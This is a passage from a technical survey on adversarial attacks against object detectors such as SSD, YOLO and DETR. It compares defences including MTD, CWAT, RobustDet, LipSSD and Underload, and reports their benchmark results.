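The three-to-one ratio of negatives to positives limits how many false detections SSD can learn from at once. If an image contains only the stop sign, with its one matched anchor, only three negatives count toward the loss. If an attack filled that scene with fifty false objects, training would correct only three anchors at a time. Liu and colleagues set the loss to zero when no anchor matches, so SSD never learns from false detections in an empty scene. SSD also has no objectness score, so it has only these few negatives for learning what background looks like under attack. None of the studies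 discussed here tested whether changing the ratio affects robustness.

FCOS has no anchors, but its training targets are also stable because it assigns objects by location and size. If it assigns a 100 by 100 pixel car to the grid with cells 16 pixels apart, about 40 locations have the target "car", and an attacker can't change that. However, FCOS doesn't start from a preset box that already roughly fits the object.

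### Three attempts to beat plain adversarial training

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacking either the classification or the localization part of an SSD's loss damaged both its labels and its boxes, but that the two gradients often pointed in different directions. They argued that attacking the summed loss therefore mixes conflicting gradients. Their multi-task method, MTD, makes two attacked copies of each training image, one for each loss, and trains on the copy with the higher total loss. Each attack is a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, they reported that MTD reached an AP50 of 29.1 under the classification attack and 48.0 on clean images, compared with 18.3 and 38.7 for plain adversarial training.

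Both copies lie within the same perturbation budget, so a perfect attack on the total loss would raise it at least as much as the better copy does. Any advantage for MTD must therefore arise because a single large step is a poor attack.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, introduced the class-weighted attack, which maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{cw} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\hat{l}_{cls}(j) + \hat{l}_{reg}(j)\big)$$

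where $C$ is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ is the number of matched anchors for class $c$. Because $n_c$ counts anchors and not objects, the car and the stop sign now carry equal weight, however many anchors each has. (Two cars with different numbers of matches are still unequal.) The hats mark losses capped at 6, so that no single anchor can dominate. Only the attack uses this loss, while the weight updates use the ordinary one. On VOC, adversarial training with this attack, or CWAT, scored 22.4 under the classification attack. An uncapped and unweighted version, in effect plain adversarial training, scored 17.3. On COCO, where images contain more classes, CWAT beat MTD by 14.2 to 13.0.

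Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attributed the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict between clean and attacked images. They took an adversarially trained SSD, trained it a little further on one kind of image, and found that its loss on the other kind increased in most cases. Their RobustDet therefore processes the two kinds with different weights. A small extra network, the discriminator, estimates from the image how to blend several sets of convolution kernels, $\theta = \sum_i \pi_i \theta_i$, so that clean and attacked images can get different blends. RobustDet reportedly scored 75.4 on clean VOC images, only 2.1 points below an undefended SSD, and 41.5 under the classification attack, which would be almost double the robustness of CWAT.

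There was already some reason for caution about these numbers. Zhang and Wang had not released their code, so Chen and colleagues implemented MTD themselves, and their version scored 22.1 under the classification attack rather than 29.1.

### What a smaller attack step revealed

Li and colleagues, who ran the backbone study, retested all three methods on VOC at 8/255. For plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT, they trained SSD on clean images first, then adversarially for 240 epochs. For RobustDet, they used the released code and weights. Each attack step was again a quarter of the budget, 2/255 instead of the full 8/255.

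| SSD on PASCAL VOC, AP50 | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT are within 1.4 points of one another in every column, too close to rank. The smaller step is probably not the only reason MTD's lead disappeared. Plain adversarial training reached 54.8 on clean images here but only 38.7 in Zhang and Wang's experiments, where SSD had no prior training on clean detection images. MTD may have looked good there partly because its baseline was weak. Li and colleagues also describe MTD slightly differently, as an attack that raises the larger of the two losses for each object,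 so this isn't an exact replication.

RobustDet is a much clearer case because Li and colleagues changed only the step size. Its score under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7, slightly below that of an undefended SSD.

The step size matters because an attack with full-budget steps, like the one inside free training, can only change each pixel value by −8, 0 or +8. More of these steps don't make the attack much stronger, which is why RobustDet still looked robust when Dong and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps to 20.

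With steps of 2 levels, the attack first changes each value in the image by 2 and can then refine the perturbation gradually. Li and colleagues found that RobustDet's discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and that several small updates easily evaded it. Dong and colleagues had expected attackers to target the discriminator, so they trained it to keep a margin between its outputs for clean and attacked images. This raised the score under the classification attack from 37.3 to 41.5, but the margin evidently did not protect against perturbations that the discriminator failed to recognise.

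If the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, RobustDet presumably processes it with kernels suited to clean images, which are very vulnerable to attack. Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD fell from about 72 to about 4 at a budget of 2/255. A small perturbation is therefore enough if the discriminator fails to detect it. The gradients pass through both the discriminator and the detector, so later attack steps can keep fooling the discriminator while doing more damage to the detector.

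Small steps are also preferable in general, because a gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current image, and a step of 8 levels may overshoot the region where that description holds. Overshooting makes the attack somewhat weaker against a conventionally trained detector, and it concealed that RobustDet's defence didn't work.

The table also gives a rough test of whether stable targets help. After plain adversarial training, SSD keeps 38% of its clean accuracy under the classification attack and Faster R-CNN keeps 32%. Both keep 69% under the regression attack and 37% under the class-weighted attack. If moving proposals seriously disrupted second-stage training, Faster R-CNN should be further behind. The comparison could still hide a modest effect, because Faster R-CNN used much larger images (1000 by 600 pixels against 300 by 300) and a different training schedule.

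SSD keeps far more accuracy under the regression attack than under the classification attack, but its preset boxes are probably not the reason, because FCOS shows the same pattern on COCO without any anchors. Preset boxes could in principle help, since an anchor that passes the matching threshold already overlaps its object well enough to count as correct for AP50. The attack therefore has to push the predicted box away from the object, not just spoil the adjustment.

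### Limiting how much each layer can amplify a perturbation

*LipSSD*, from July 2026, changes the layers of SSD so that small changes in the image cannot grow too much on their way through the network. The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if, for every image $x$ and perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

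The constants of successive layers multiply, so 20 layers that can each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5 could together stretch it by a factor of more than 3,000. The stack cannot stretch a perturbation if none of its layers can.

For a convolution, the constant equals the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Capping this value at 1 would be enough for the guarantee, but the smaller singular values would then shrink the gradients layer by layer and make the network hard to train. LipSSD instead brings all the singular values close to 1. It rescales the reshaped kernel matrix $M$ and repeatedly applies

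$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

This changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values within small groups without discarding any. It changes most of the pooling layers in a similar way.

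LipSSD's Lipschitz constraint doesn't cover the branch that predicts boxes, and one pooling layer can still stretch its input by a factor of three. NMS and the score threshold are the same as in ordinary SSD. LipSSD therefore offers no formal guarantee about its detections. A variant called SLipSSD rescales the convolutions, which improves clean accuracy but allows a larger Lipschitz constant.

SSD was chosen mostly because its layers are easy to constrain. DETR was ruled out because there is no settled way to bound the Lipschitz constant of self-attention, the core operation of a transformer. The proposals and feature pooling of two-stage detectors are harder to control than plain convolutions, and so are some of the modules in YOLO. SSD is also a common test bed for robustness. Anchors were not a factor in the choice. In any detector built this way, the constraint rules out starting from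 an ordinary pre-trained backbone, which probably lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD, but detection is no slower.

The experiments limit the total size of the perturbation (its $\ell_2$ norm) rather than the change to each pixel, so the scores aren't comparable with those at 8/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 3 on a 300 by 300 image corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 levels out of 255, though an attacker can concentrate the change in a few places. At this limit, the classification attack reduced an ordinary SSD's score on VOC from 78.7 to 1.8. LipSSD, with no adversarial training, scored 16.6 under the same attack and 33.2 under the regression attack, but only 56.6 on clean images. That is 22 points below the ordinary SSD, about as much as SSD lost from plain adversarial training in Li and colleagues'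 experiments. SLipSSD scored 65.1 on clean images and 7.4 under the classification attack.

*LipSSD* also combines the constraint with MTD, using the SLipSSD variant. The tests include DAG and three attacks that create false objects, erase real ones or change their labels. MTD trains only on the classification and regression attacks.

| AP50 on PASCAL VOC, $\ell_2$ budget of 5 | Clean | Classification | Regression | DAG | False objects | Erased objects | Changed labels |
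|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary training | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD, ordinary training | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training alone improves robustness far more here than SLipSSD's constraint alone, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Adding the constraint to MTD lowers the scores by 3.6 and 1.4 points on the two attacks that MTD trains on, and raises them by 1.6 to 15.3 points on the other four. This is plausibly because adversarial training partly fits the detector to its training attacks, while a limit on sensitivity is not tied to any of them. The constraint helps mostly against attacks that change labels, and only slightly against attacks that erase objects.

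The SSD in the third row has no batch normalization, a common operation that rescales features during training. A version that kept it and followed Zhang and Wang's original procedure more closely scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the classification attack, compared with 64.1 and 16.8 for the third-row SSD. These training details affect both scores more than the Lipschitz constraint does, and they make it risky to compare robust SSDs from different papers.

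The constraint reduces clean accuracy much less on simpler datasets. KITTI, a set of driving scenes, has three classes in this experiment, and LARD has one, airport runways. LipSSD lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD. Under the classification attack at a budget of 1, it scored 65.3 on KITTI, compared with 22.9 for an ordinary SSD. On LARD the scores were 22.4 and 2.6, so LipSSD still lost most of its accuracy.

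### Separating anchors from the rest of the detector

The constraint also works without anchors. In an appendix, *LipSSD* applies it to FCOS, again leaving the final box predictions unconstrained. Under the classification attack at a budget of 1, the score rose from 35.1 to 69.0 on KITTI and from 16.0 to 67.1 on LARD. Clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points on KITTI and 7.7 on LARD. The appendix doesn't include an adversarially trained FCOS, so it doesn't show whether the pattern of worse scores on familiar attacks and better scores on unfamiliar ones would carry over.

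These experiments include ordinary versions of SSD and FCOS with the same type of backbone, VGG, which is the closest thing to a comparison of single-stage detectors with and without anchors. On KITTI, the two have similar clean accuracy (79.8 for SSD and 78.7 for FCOS), and FCOS does better under all six attacks, often by a wide margin. On LARD, FCOS does better under the classification attack (16.0 to SSD's 2.6) but worse under the attack that erases objects (5.2 to 16.0). Even if FCOS had done better throughout, it would be hard to attribute this to its lack of anchors, since it also combines its feature grids differently and adds the centre-ness score. The comparison is also limited because neither detector was adversarially trained.

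Zhang and Wang applied MTD to several detectors, but all of them use anchors. Their main comparison changes the backbone along with the detector, but they also tested SSD with other backbones, which allows a fairer comparison. With DarkNet-53, SSD scored 26.2 under DAG, its variant FSSD scored 29.4, and YOLOv3 scored 27.6. Under a version of R-AP, SSD scored 46.6, FSSD 46.8 and YOLOv3 44.3. The gap was larger with ResNet-50. Under R-AP, SSD scored 39.1, while RFB, a variant with different feature layers, scored 48.7. The design of the detection head can therefore make some difference, at least in these early tests, but the anchors are not the only thing that varies.

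None of the studies discussed here measures how changing only the anchors affects a detector under attack. Liu and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on clean images. Removing the widest and tallest anchors from SSD lowered its VOC score from 74.3 to 73.7, and removing the moderately wide and tall ones as well lowered it to 71.6. Repeating this with adversarial training would take fairly little work, since the backbone, the feature grids and the training procedure could all stay the same.

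## What has adversarial training achieved in YOLO detectors?

YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 give every candidate box a separate objectness score, which SSD lacks. Attacks on this score are very effective, and the few attempts to train against them have had mixed results. Newer versions no longer have the score, so some findings from the older versions may not apply to them.

### One score that can erase any object

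For each candidate box, YOLOv3 outputs a position and size, an objectness score $\hat{C}$ and a probability $\hat{p}^c$ for every class $c$. Its confidence in a label is the product $\hat{C} \cdot \hat{p}^c$. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) explains that YOLO first drops every box whose objectness is below a threshold, usually 0.25, and then every box whose highest product is below the same threshold. The remaining boxes go to NMS.

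Suppose the box around the parked car has an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.95, for a confidence of 0.86. If a perturbation lowers the objectness to 0.2, the box disappears, even if the "car" probability rises to 1. Lowering the objectness would also remove the box around a bicycle or a pedestrian, so an attacker who wants to remove every detection can ignore the classes.

During training, the objectness loss is

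$$\mathcal{L}_{obj} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log \hat{C}_i \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i \notin M} \log(1 - \hat{C}_i)$$

where $M$ is the set of boxes matched to an object and $\lambda$ is a weight for the background boxes. The class and position losses cover only matched boxes, so YOLO learns what background looks like entirely from the second sum. That sum has no limit like SSD's three negatives per match, so every false object counts. This should make it easier to train YOLO against false detections than SSD, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

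Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks around this score. Each attack runs PGD with a list of detections as its target:

- The vanishing attack uses an empty list and lowers the training loss for it. With no objects there are no matched boxes, so only the background sum remains, and lowering it pushes every objectness score towards 0.
- The fabrication attack takes the detections from the clean image and raises the loss for them. Nearly all candidate boxes are background, so the easiest way to do this is probably to raise objectness all over the image.
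- The mislabelling attack keeps the boxes but gives each a wrong label, such as the least likely one, and lowers the loss for this false list.

A later account of the same attacks, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses the objectness loss directly for vanishing and fabrication. Chow and colleagues tested undefended detectors at a budget of about 8/255, with ten steps of a quarter of the budget:

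| Average precision on PASCAL VOC | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| SSD, 300-pixel images | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| SSD, 512-pixel images | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

SSD keeps slightly more accuracy than YOLOv3 under the vanishing attack, which fits the idea that a separate objectness score makes objects easier to erase. But the backbones may explain the difference, and all of these scores are too low to be useful in practice. The mislabelling results in the last column matter more for defence. Mislabelling ruins the detector even though it leaves the objects in place, so making objectness robust would not be enough.

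### Training YOLOv4 against objectness attacks

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, split YOLOv4's loss into objectness, location and classification, and attacked each separately. They used two sets of driving images, KITTI and COCO_traffic. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images in three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and they used half of the images for training. COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight classes and 71,536 training images.

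On KITTI, YOLOv4 scored 80.1 without an attack. Ten PGD steps at 8/255 lowered the score by 10.7 points when they targeted the location loss, 9.6 for the classification loss and 55.8 for the objectness loss. Choi and Tian therefore describe the objectness attack as 45 points more effective. However, attacking the ordinary total loss lowered the score by 55.5 points. Objectness evidently dominates the total loss, so an attacker gains almost nothing by targeting it alone.

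The classification attack did little here, although it reduced the accuracy of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR to almost nothing. In those three detectors, the classification loss also covers background, so raising it can erase objects or create false ones. In YOLOv4, it covers only the class of a matched box. Even so, TOG's mislabelling attack shows that wrong labels alone can ruin a YOLO detector. Choi and Tian's classification attack is probably weaker because several boxes usually overlap each object. It changes the label of the matched box, but neighbouring boxes can still carry the right one. TOG's attack uses the full loss, which also lowers the neighbouring boxes' objectness.

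For training, Choi and Tian extended Zhang and Wang's MTD with a third attacked copy of each image, for objectness. They trained on the copy with the highest total loss together with the clean image, using single-step attacks at 4/255. The objectness copy is thus only a candidate, and the total loss decides whether training uses it. They also trained a version that always used the objectness copy. The test was a ten-step objectness attack at 4/255:

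| YOLOv4, AP50 under the objectness attack | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| MTD (location or classification copy) | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Objectness copy only | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of the three copies | 42.3 | 34.8 |

The 21-point gain on KITTI is relative to a detector with no defence. The gain over plain adversarial training is 9.8 points, which is still large. On COCO_traffic, however, the objectness-only version is 1.3 points worse than plain adversarial training, and the strongest-of-three version is only 0.2 points better. Choi and Tian suggest that the location and classification gradients conflict more on KITTI, so ignoring both helps there. That may be right, but COCO_traffic has about nineteen times as many training images, so its result deserves more weight.

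Another reason for caution is that Choi and Tian tested the trained models only against the objectness and total-loss attacks, which are nearly the same attack on YOLOv4. They also did not report clean accuracy after adversarial training. Their attack looks weak, too. At 8/255 it left an undefended YOLOv4 with 24.3 points, while TOG's image-specific attacks left YOLOv3 with about 7 or less, though on other datasets. A stronger attack would probably lower every score in the table.

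### What newer YOLO versions change

YOLOv8 has no objectness score. It gives each box one score per class and treats a box as background if all of them are low. To erase the car, an attacker now has to lower the "car" score specifically, rather than an objectness score shared by all classes. This is probably not much harder, because the other class scores are already low. To create a false object, the attacker needs to raise only one of 80 class scores above the threshold, whereas earlier versions required objectness and a class score to be high together. Both points are inferences from the design. For defence, this means Choi and Tian's third copy has no separate loss to attack in YOLOv8, because the classification loss replaces the objectness loss.

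In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, perturbations computed on the largest YOLOv8 model also fooled smaller YOLOv8 models, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, so switching to one of these detectors without adversarial training did not prevent the attack.

Label assignment has changed too. YOLOv3 matches objects to boxes by position and by overlap with the anchors, so, as in SSD, a perturbation cannot alter the match. Recent versions, including YOLOv8, take the detector's own predictions into account. *YOLOv10* (2024) rates each pairing of a prediction and an object by

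$$m = s \cdot p^{\alpha} \cdot \text{IoU}^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prediction's grid location lies inside the object and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the predicted probability of the object's class, and IoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The predictions with the highest $m$ get the object as their target.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 6$, a prediction inside the car with a probability of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.8 has an $m$ of 0.23. A second prediction inside the car, with a probability of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.78, has an $m$ of 0.19. If a perturbation lowers the first prediction's IoU to 0.75, its $m$ drops to 0.16 and the second ranks higher. This should do little harm when several predictions are matched to each object, as in YOLOv8, because other predictions inside the car's box are still matched to it.

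YOLOv10 trains two heads, one that matches several predictions to each object and one that matches only the prediction with the highest $m$. After training, the detector keeps only the second head, which has learned to give one box per object and so needs no NMS. In this head, a swap changes the target of the prediction that loses its match from "car" to background, much as in DETR.

According to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the whole series, YOLOv10 stops the gradient at the one-to-one head. The backbone therefore learns only from the other head, and unstable one-to-one targets cannot disturb it, which probably limits the damage. But the same stop cuts the path from the one-to-one loss back to the pixels. If a researcher applied plain adversarial training to the standard code, the inner attack would target only the head that YOLOv10 later discards. The perturbations might still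 work on the remaining head, since both use the same features, but this needs testing.

Missing gradients are also a problem in evaluation, because they weaken the attack and make a detector look robust when it isn't. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by rerunning the one-to-one head on features that were still attached to the computation graph.

### Flooding NMS with boxes

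An attacker can also make a detector too slow to use. The network itself does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, but NMS compares boxes in pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload* (not the Chen and colleagues who proposed class-weighted training), estimate its running time as

$$T = k\,\big(|C|^2 + |B|\,|C|\big)$$

where $C$ is the set of boxes that enter NMS, $B$ is the set that survives and $k$ depends on the hardware. At most, all boxes survive, which doubles the time compared with almost none surviving. Sending in ten times as many boxes multiplies the time by a hundred, once there are enough boxes for the fixed overhead not to matter. YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidates for a 640 by 640 image, and on a clean image the confidence threshold removes nearly all of them.

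*Phantom Sponges* uses one perturbation for all images. Its loss raises the confidence of boxes below the threshold, shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, and is designed to preserve the original detections so that nobody notices the attack. (Comparing each box with all the remaining ones takes about $|C|^2/2$ comparisons, although Shapira and colleagues call the worst case for NMS factorial.) In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Slowing the detector more makes the attack easier to notice. One setting sent 13,800 boxes into NMS and preserved 56% of the original objects, while another sent 19,200 and preserved 18%.

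*Overload* only raises confidence, dropping the terms for box size and overlap because it matters so little whether boxes survive NMS. It divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells that still have few boxes. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, it made YOLOv5s about 13 times slower. On over 90% of the images, more than 20,000 false boxes entered NMS.

These slowdowns depend heavily on the set-up. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses EVADE, an independent evaluation that tested four such attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. From separate timing tests, EVADE concluded that attacks could not push NMS past a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. YOLOv8 also passes at most about 8,000 boxes to NMS, compared with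 25,000 for YOLOv5. If NMS time grows with the square of the number of boxes, this difference alone cuts the worst-case time by a factor of nearly ten.

### Adversarial training against the flood

In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 against these attacks using a method called Underload. They found that perturbations from the objectness loss affect the detector's output in nearly the same way as those from Overload's loss, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with at most 0.2 for perturbations from the classification loss. Underload therefore attacks objectness during training, and for YOLOv8 it uses the part of the classification loss that plays the same role.

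False boxes appear in the background before they appear on real objects, because a smaller perturbation can create them there. Underload leaves most of each object's area clean and perturbs the rest of the image. It then shrinks the clean areas in rounds until an attack produces few enough boxes for the device to process in time. On VOC, robust accuracy peaked when the clean area was about 0.9 times the size of the object.

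| AP50 on PASCAL VOC | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, Overload | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.3 | 4.5 | 82.5 | 7.7 |
| MTD | 57.7 | 49.4 | 68.8 | 53.0 |
| Choi and Tian's method | 55.9 | 49.2 | 68.7 | 62.4 |
| Underload | 68.9 | 53.3 | 72.6 | 66.5 |

Underload does best of the three defences in every column, and it restored the frame rate under attack on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second. Its lead is much smaller on COCO, where YOLOv8s scored 45.7 on clean images and 42.0 under Overload with Underload, compared with 43.6 and 40.6 with MTD.

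With Underload, YOLOv8s keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on VOC under attack, while SSD keeps 38% after plain adversarial training. This doesn't show that YOLOv8 is the more robust design, because Wang and colleagues trained at a budget of only 1/255 and their main results cover latency attacks, which try to add boxes, but no attacks that try to remove or relabel the correct ones. Underload may well do worse against a vanishing attack, which would perturb the areas that training mostly left clean.

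Of the defences tabulated in the survey by Gu and colleagues, only Underload adversarially trains a detector against latency attacks. The survey also covers simpler remedies, such as capping the number of boxes that enter NMS. This limits NMS's running time whatever the attack, but a low cap can discard real objects in a crowded scene.

YOLOv10 does not use NMS, so attacks cannot slow it by flooding NMS with false boxes. In *TrackFlood*, its running time stayed within 1% of normal under every attack, but the false boxes slowed the tracker, which links detections from one video frame to the next. With a common tracker and a single perturbation for all frames, detection and tracking together took 1.47 times as long at 8/255, and every frame still met its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, they took 6.9 times as long and 62% of frames missed the deadline. Adversarial training that suppresses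 false boxes should help here too, but the only defence *TrackFlood* tests is a cap on the number of detections that reach the tracker.

### The missing robust backbones

YOLOv8 and later versions are widely used, but surprisingly little work has trained them adversarially. Some of the recent work concerns patches, which a later section covers. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) finds that adversarial training alone does not protect YOLOv10 well enough, and *AdROD* (2026) uses a small YOLO trained against patches as a baseline. A comparison on infrared images, also in a later section, includes YOLOv8. No study seems to have adversarially trained a recent YOLO version at 4/255 or 8/255 on ordinary photographs and then tested it against the classification, regression and class-weighted attacks.

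In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why they left YOLO out of their experiments. They write that successful adversarial training of a detector requires an adversarially pre-trained backbone. Such backbones exist for standard networks like ResNet-50, but current YOLO versions use custom backbones, and nobody had released robust weights for them. Producing those weights would have meant adversarially training each backbone on all of ImageNet, which was beyond the scope of their project. No robust YOLO backbone appears to have been released since.

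Adversarial training of a detector does not strictly require adversarial pre-training. Underload started from ordinary pre-trained weights, and plain adversarial training gave Faster R-CNN some robustness from the same kind of start. But adversarial pre-training improves robustness so much that a YOLO detector without it would start at a serious disadvantage against a Faster R-CNN that had it, and we would learn little about the effect of their detection heads by comparing the two.

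Researchers could avoid pre-training a backbone themselves by putting a YOLO head on a standard one that has already been adversarially pre-trained, such as ResNet-50. Chow and colleagues' YOLOv3 with MobileNet shows that a YOLO head can work with a backbone other than its own. The ResNet-50 version might lose some of YOLO's speed, but researchers could compare it directly with Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on the same backbone.

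## How does one-to-one matching affect attacks on DETR-style detectors and their training?

In DETR, unlike SSD, a perturbation can change which query is matched to which object. This changes the queries' training targets, which could make adversarial training harder. It also complicates the attack, because the loss the attacker tries to raise depends on a matching that can change at every step. There is some evidence that this disrupts attacks, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on adversarial training.

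### How a perturbation flips the pairing

With 100 queries and the four objects in the street photograph, there are about 94 million ways to give each object its own query. The Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest one without trying them all. Two queries and two objects are enough to show what an attack can do:

| Matching cost | Car, clean image | Bicycle, clean image | Car, attacked image | Bicycle, attacked image |
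|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Query 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

(DETR's real costs can be negative, because they subtract a probability. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which pairing is cheapest.)

On the clean image, assigning the car to query 1 and the bicycle to query 2 gives a total matching cost of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while the opposite pairing gives 1.7. On the attacked image, the original pairing gives 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 and the opposite pairing gives 1.1, so the pairing flips and query 1's training target changes from the car to the bicycle.

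The attacker is therefore maximising a minimum:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} C_{i,\sigma(i)}(x+\delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ assigns each object $i$ its own query $\sigma(i)$, and $C$ is the matching cost. The perturbation in the example raised the cost of the original pairing by 1.0, but the minimum cost over all pairings rose by only 0.6.

Changes in the matching don't in themselves make DETR more robust. Average precision doesn't depend on which query detects an object, so if two queries merely swap roles, every detection is still correct. Using the minimum-cost matching even helps the attacker here, because a harmless swap doesn't raise the loss. But each PGD step follows the gradient for the current pairing, so when the pairing changes, the next step works on different predictions and may undo some of the earlier progress.

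The formula is also simplified in that DETR chooses the pairing by a cost that contains the probability $\hat{p}$, but computes the loss with $-\log \hat{p}$. Carion and colleagues used plain probabilities in the cost to keep the class term on a similar scale to the box term, and found that this worked better. As a result, the lowest-cost pairing doesn't always have the lowest loss. Suppose the box terms are equal, query 1 gives "car" 0.6 and "bicycle" 0.3, and query 2 gives "car" 0.3 and "bicycle" 0.02. The algorithm pairs query 1 with the car and query 2 with the bicycle because the total probability is higher (0.62 against 0.60), but the classification loss is 4.4, compared with 2.4 for the opposite pairing. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore switch the pairing and abruptly lower the loss by 2.0, a jump that the gradient doesn't capture.

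*How to Backpropagate through Hungarian in Your DETR?* (2022) proposes a matching cost that agrees with the loss. If the two agreed exactly, the loss would not jump when the matching changes. The paper's experiments are limited and concern ordinary training, but the same change to the matching cost might make PGD more reliable against DETR.

When a query's match changes, the effect on the weight update depends on its new target. DETR divides the classification loss by 10 for queries whose target is "no object", because they vastly outnumber the others. If a car's match moves from one query to another, the query that lost the car is therefore trained towards "no object" at only a tenth of the full weight. When two queries exchange objects, the classification loss keeps its full weight for both.

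### Evidence that flips disturb an attack

The closest thing to a direct test comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a detector during training. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes them by training the detector further on adversarial examples. One of its detectors is DINO, a successor to DETR that also uses Hungarian matching. The method worked better on DINO when the attack used to generate those examples targeted every prediction whose IoU with the chosen object exceeded 0.5, rather than only the prediction that Hungarian matching paired with that object.

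The paper's explanation is that the attack changes class scores, which help determine the pairing, so it can end up targeting different predictions from one step to the next. The paper calls this a "moving-target problem". FCOS and YOLOv5 don't have it because they assign objects by geometry alone. The explanation is plausible, but the IoU rule changes two things at once. It keeps class scores out of the matching, and it makes the attack target all overlapping predictions instead of one per object. Keeping the clean image's pairing throughout the attack would show how much the changes in pairing matter on their own.

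If flips in the matching do weaken PGD, a DETR-style detector could score higher than FCOS under a standard attack simply because the attack works less well on it. Researchers could check this with little extra compute by running each attack twice, once recomputing the pairing at every step and once keeping the pairing from the clean image, and reporting the lower score for each image set.

### What DN-DETR measured

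*DN-DETR* contains the best-known measurement of unstable matching. For each query $n$, $V_n^i$ records which object the query is matched to after epoch $i$ (one pass through the training data), or −1 if it has none. The instability of an image is the number of queries whose entry has changed since the previous epoch:

$$IS^i = \sum_{n} \mathbb{1}\big(V_n^i \neq V_n^{i-1}\big)$$

An object that moves to a previously unmatched query changes two entries, so with an average of 7.36 objects per COCO validation image, the average instability can be at most 14.72. The flip between the car and the bicycle would score 2. Over 12 epochs, DN-DETR's instability stayed below that of DAB-DETR, the detector it extends.

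This index measures how the pairing on a given clean image changes as the weights change. Adversarial training changes the pixels as well. Researchers could also use the index to compare the pairing on a clean image with the pairing on its attacked copy, but no study seems to have done so for DETR or its successors.

It is also unclear how much unstable matching harms ordinary training. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* tested this by training a new DETR with fixed pairings taken from a fully trained one. According to *DN-DETR*, the fixed pairings helped only early in training and made little difference to final accuracy. The matching may stabilize on its own once the predictions are good, but it might not under adversarial training, because each new perturbation can disturb it again.

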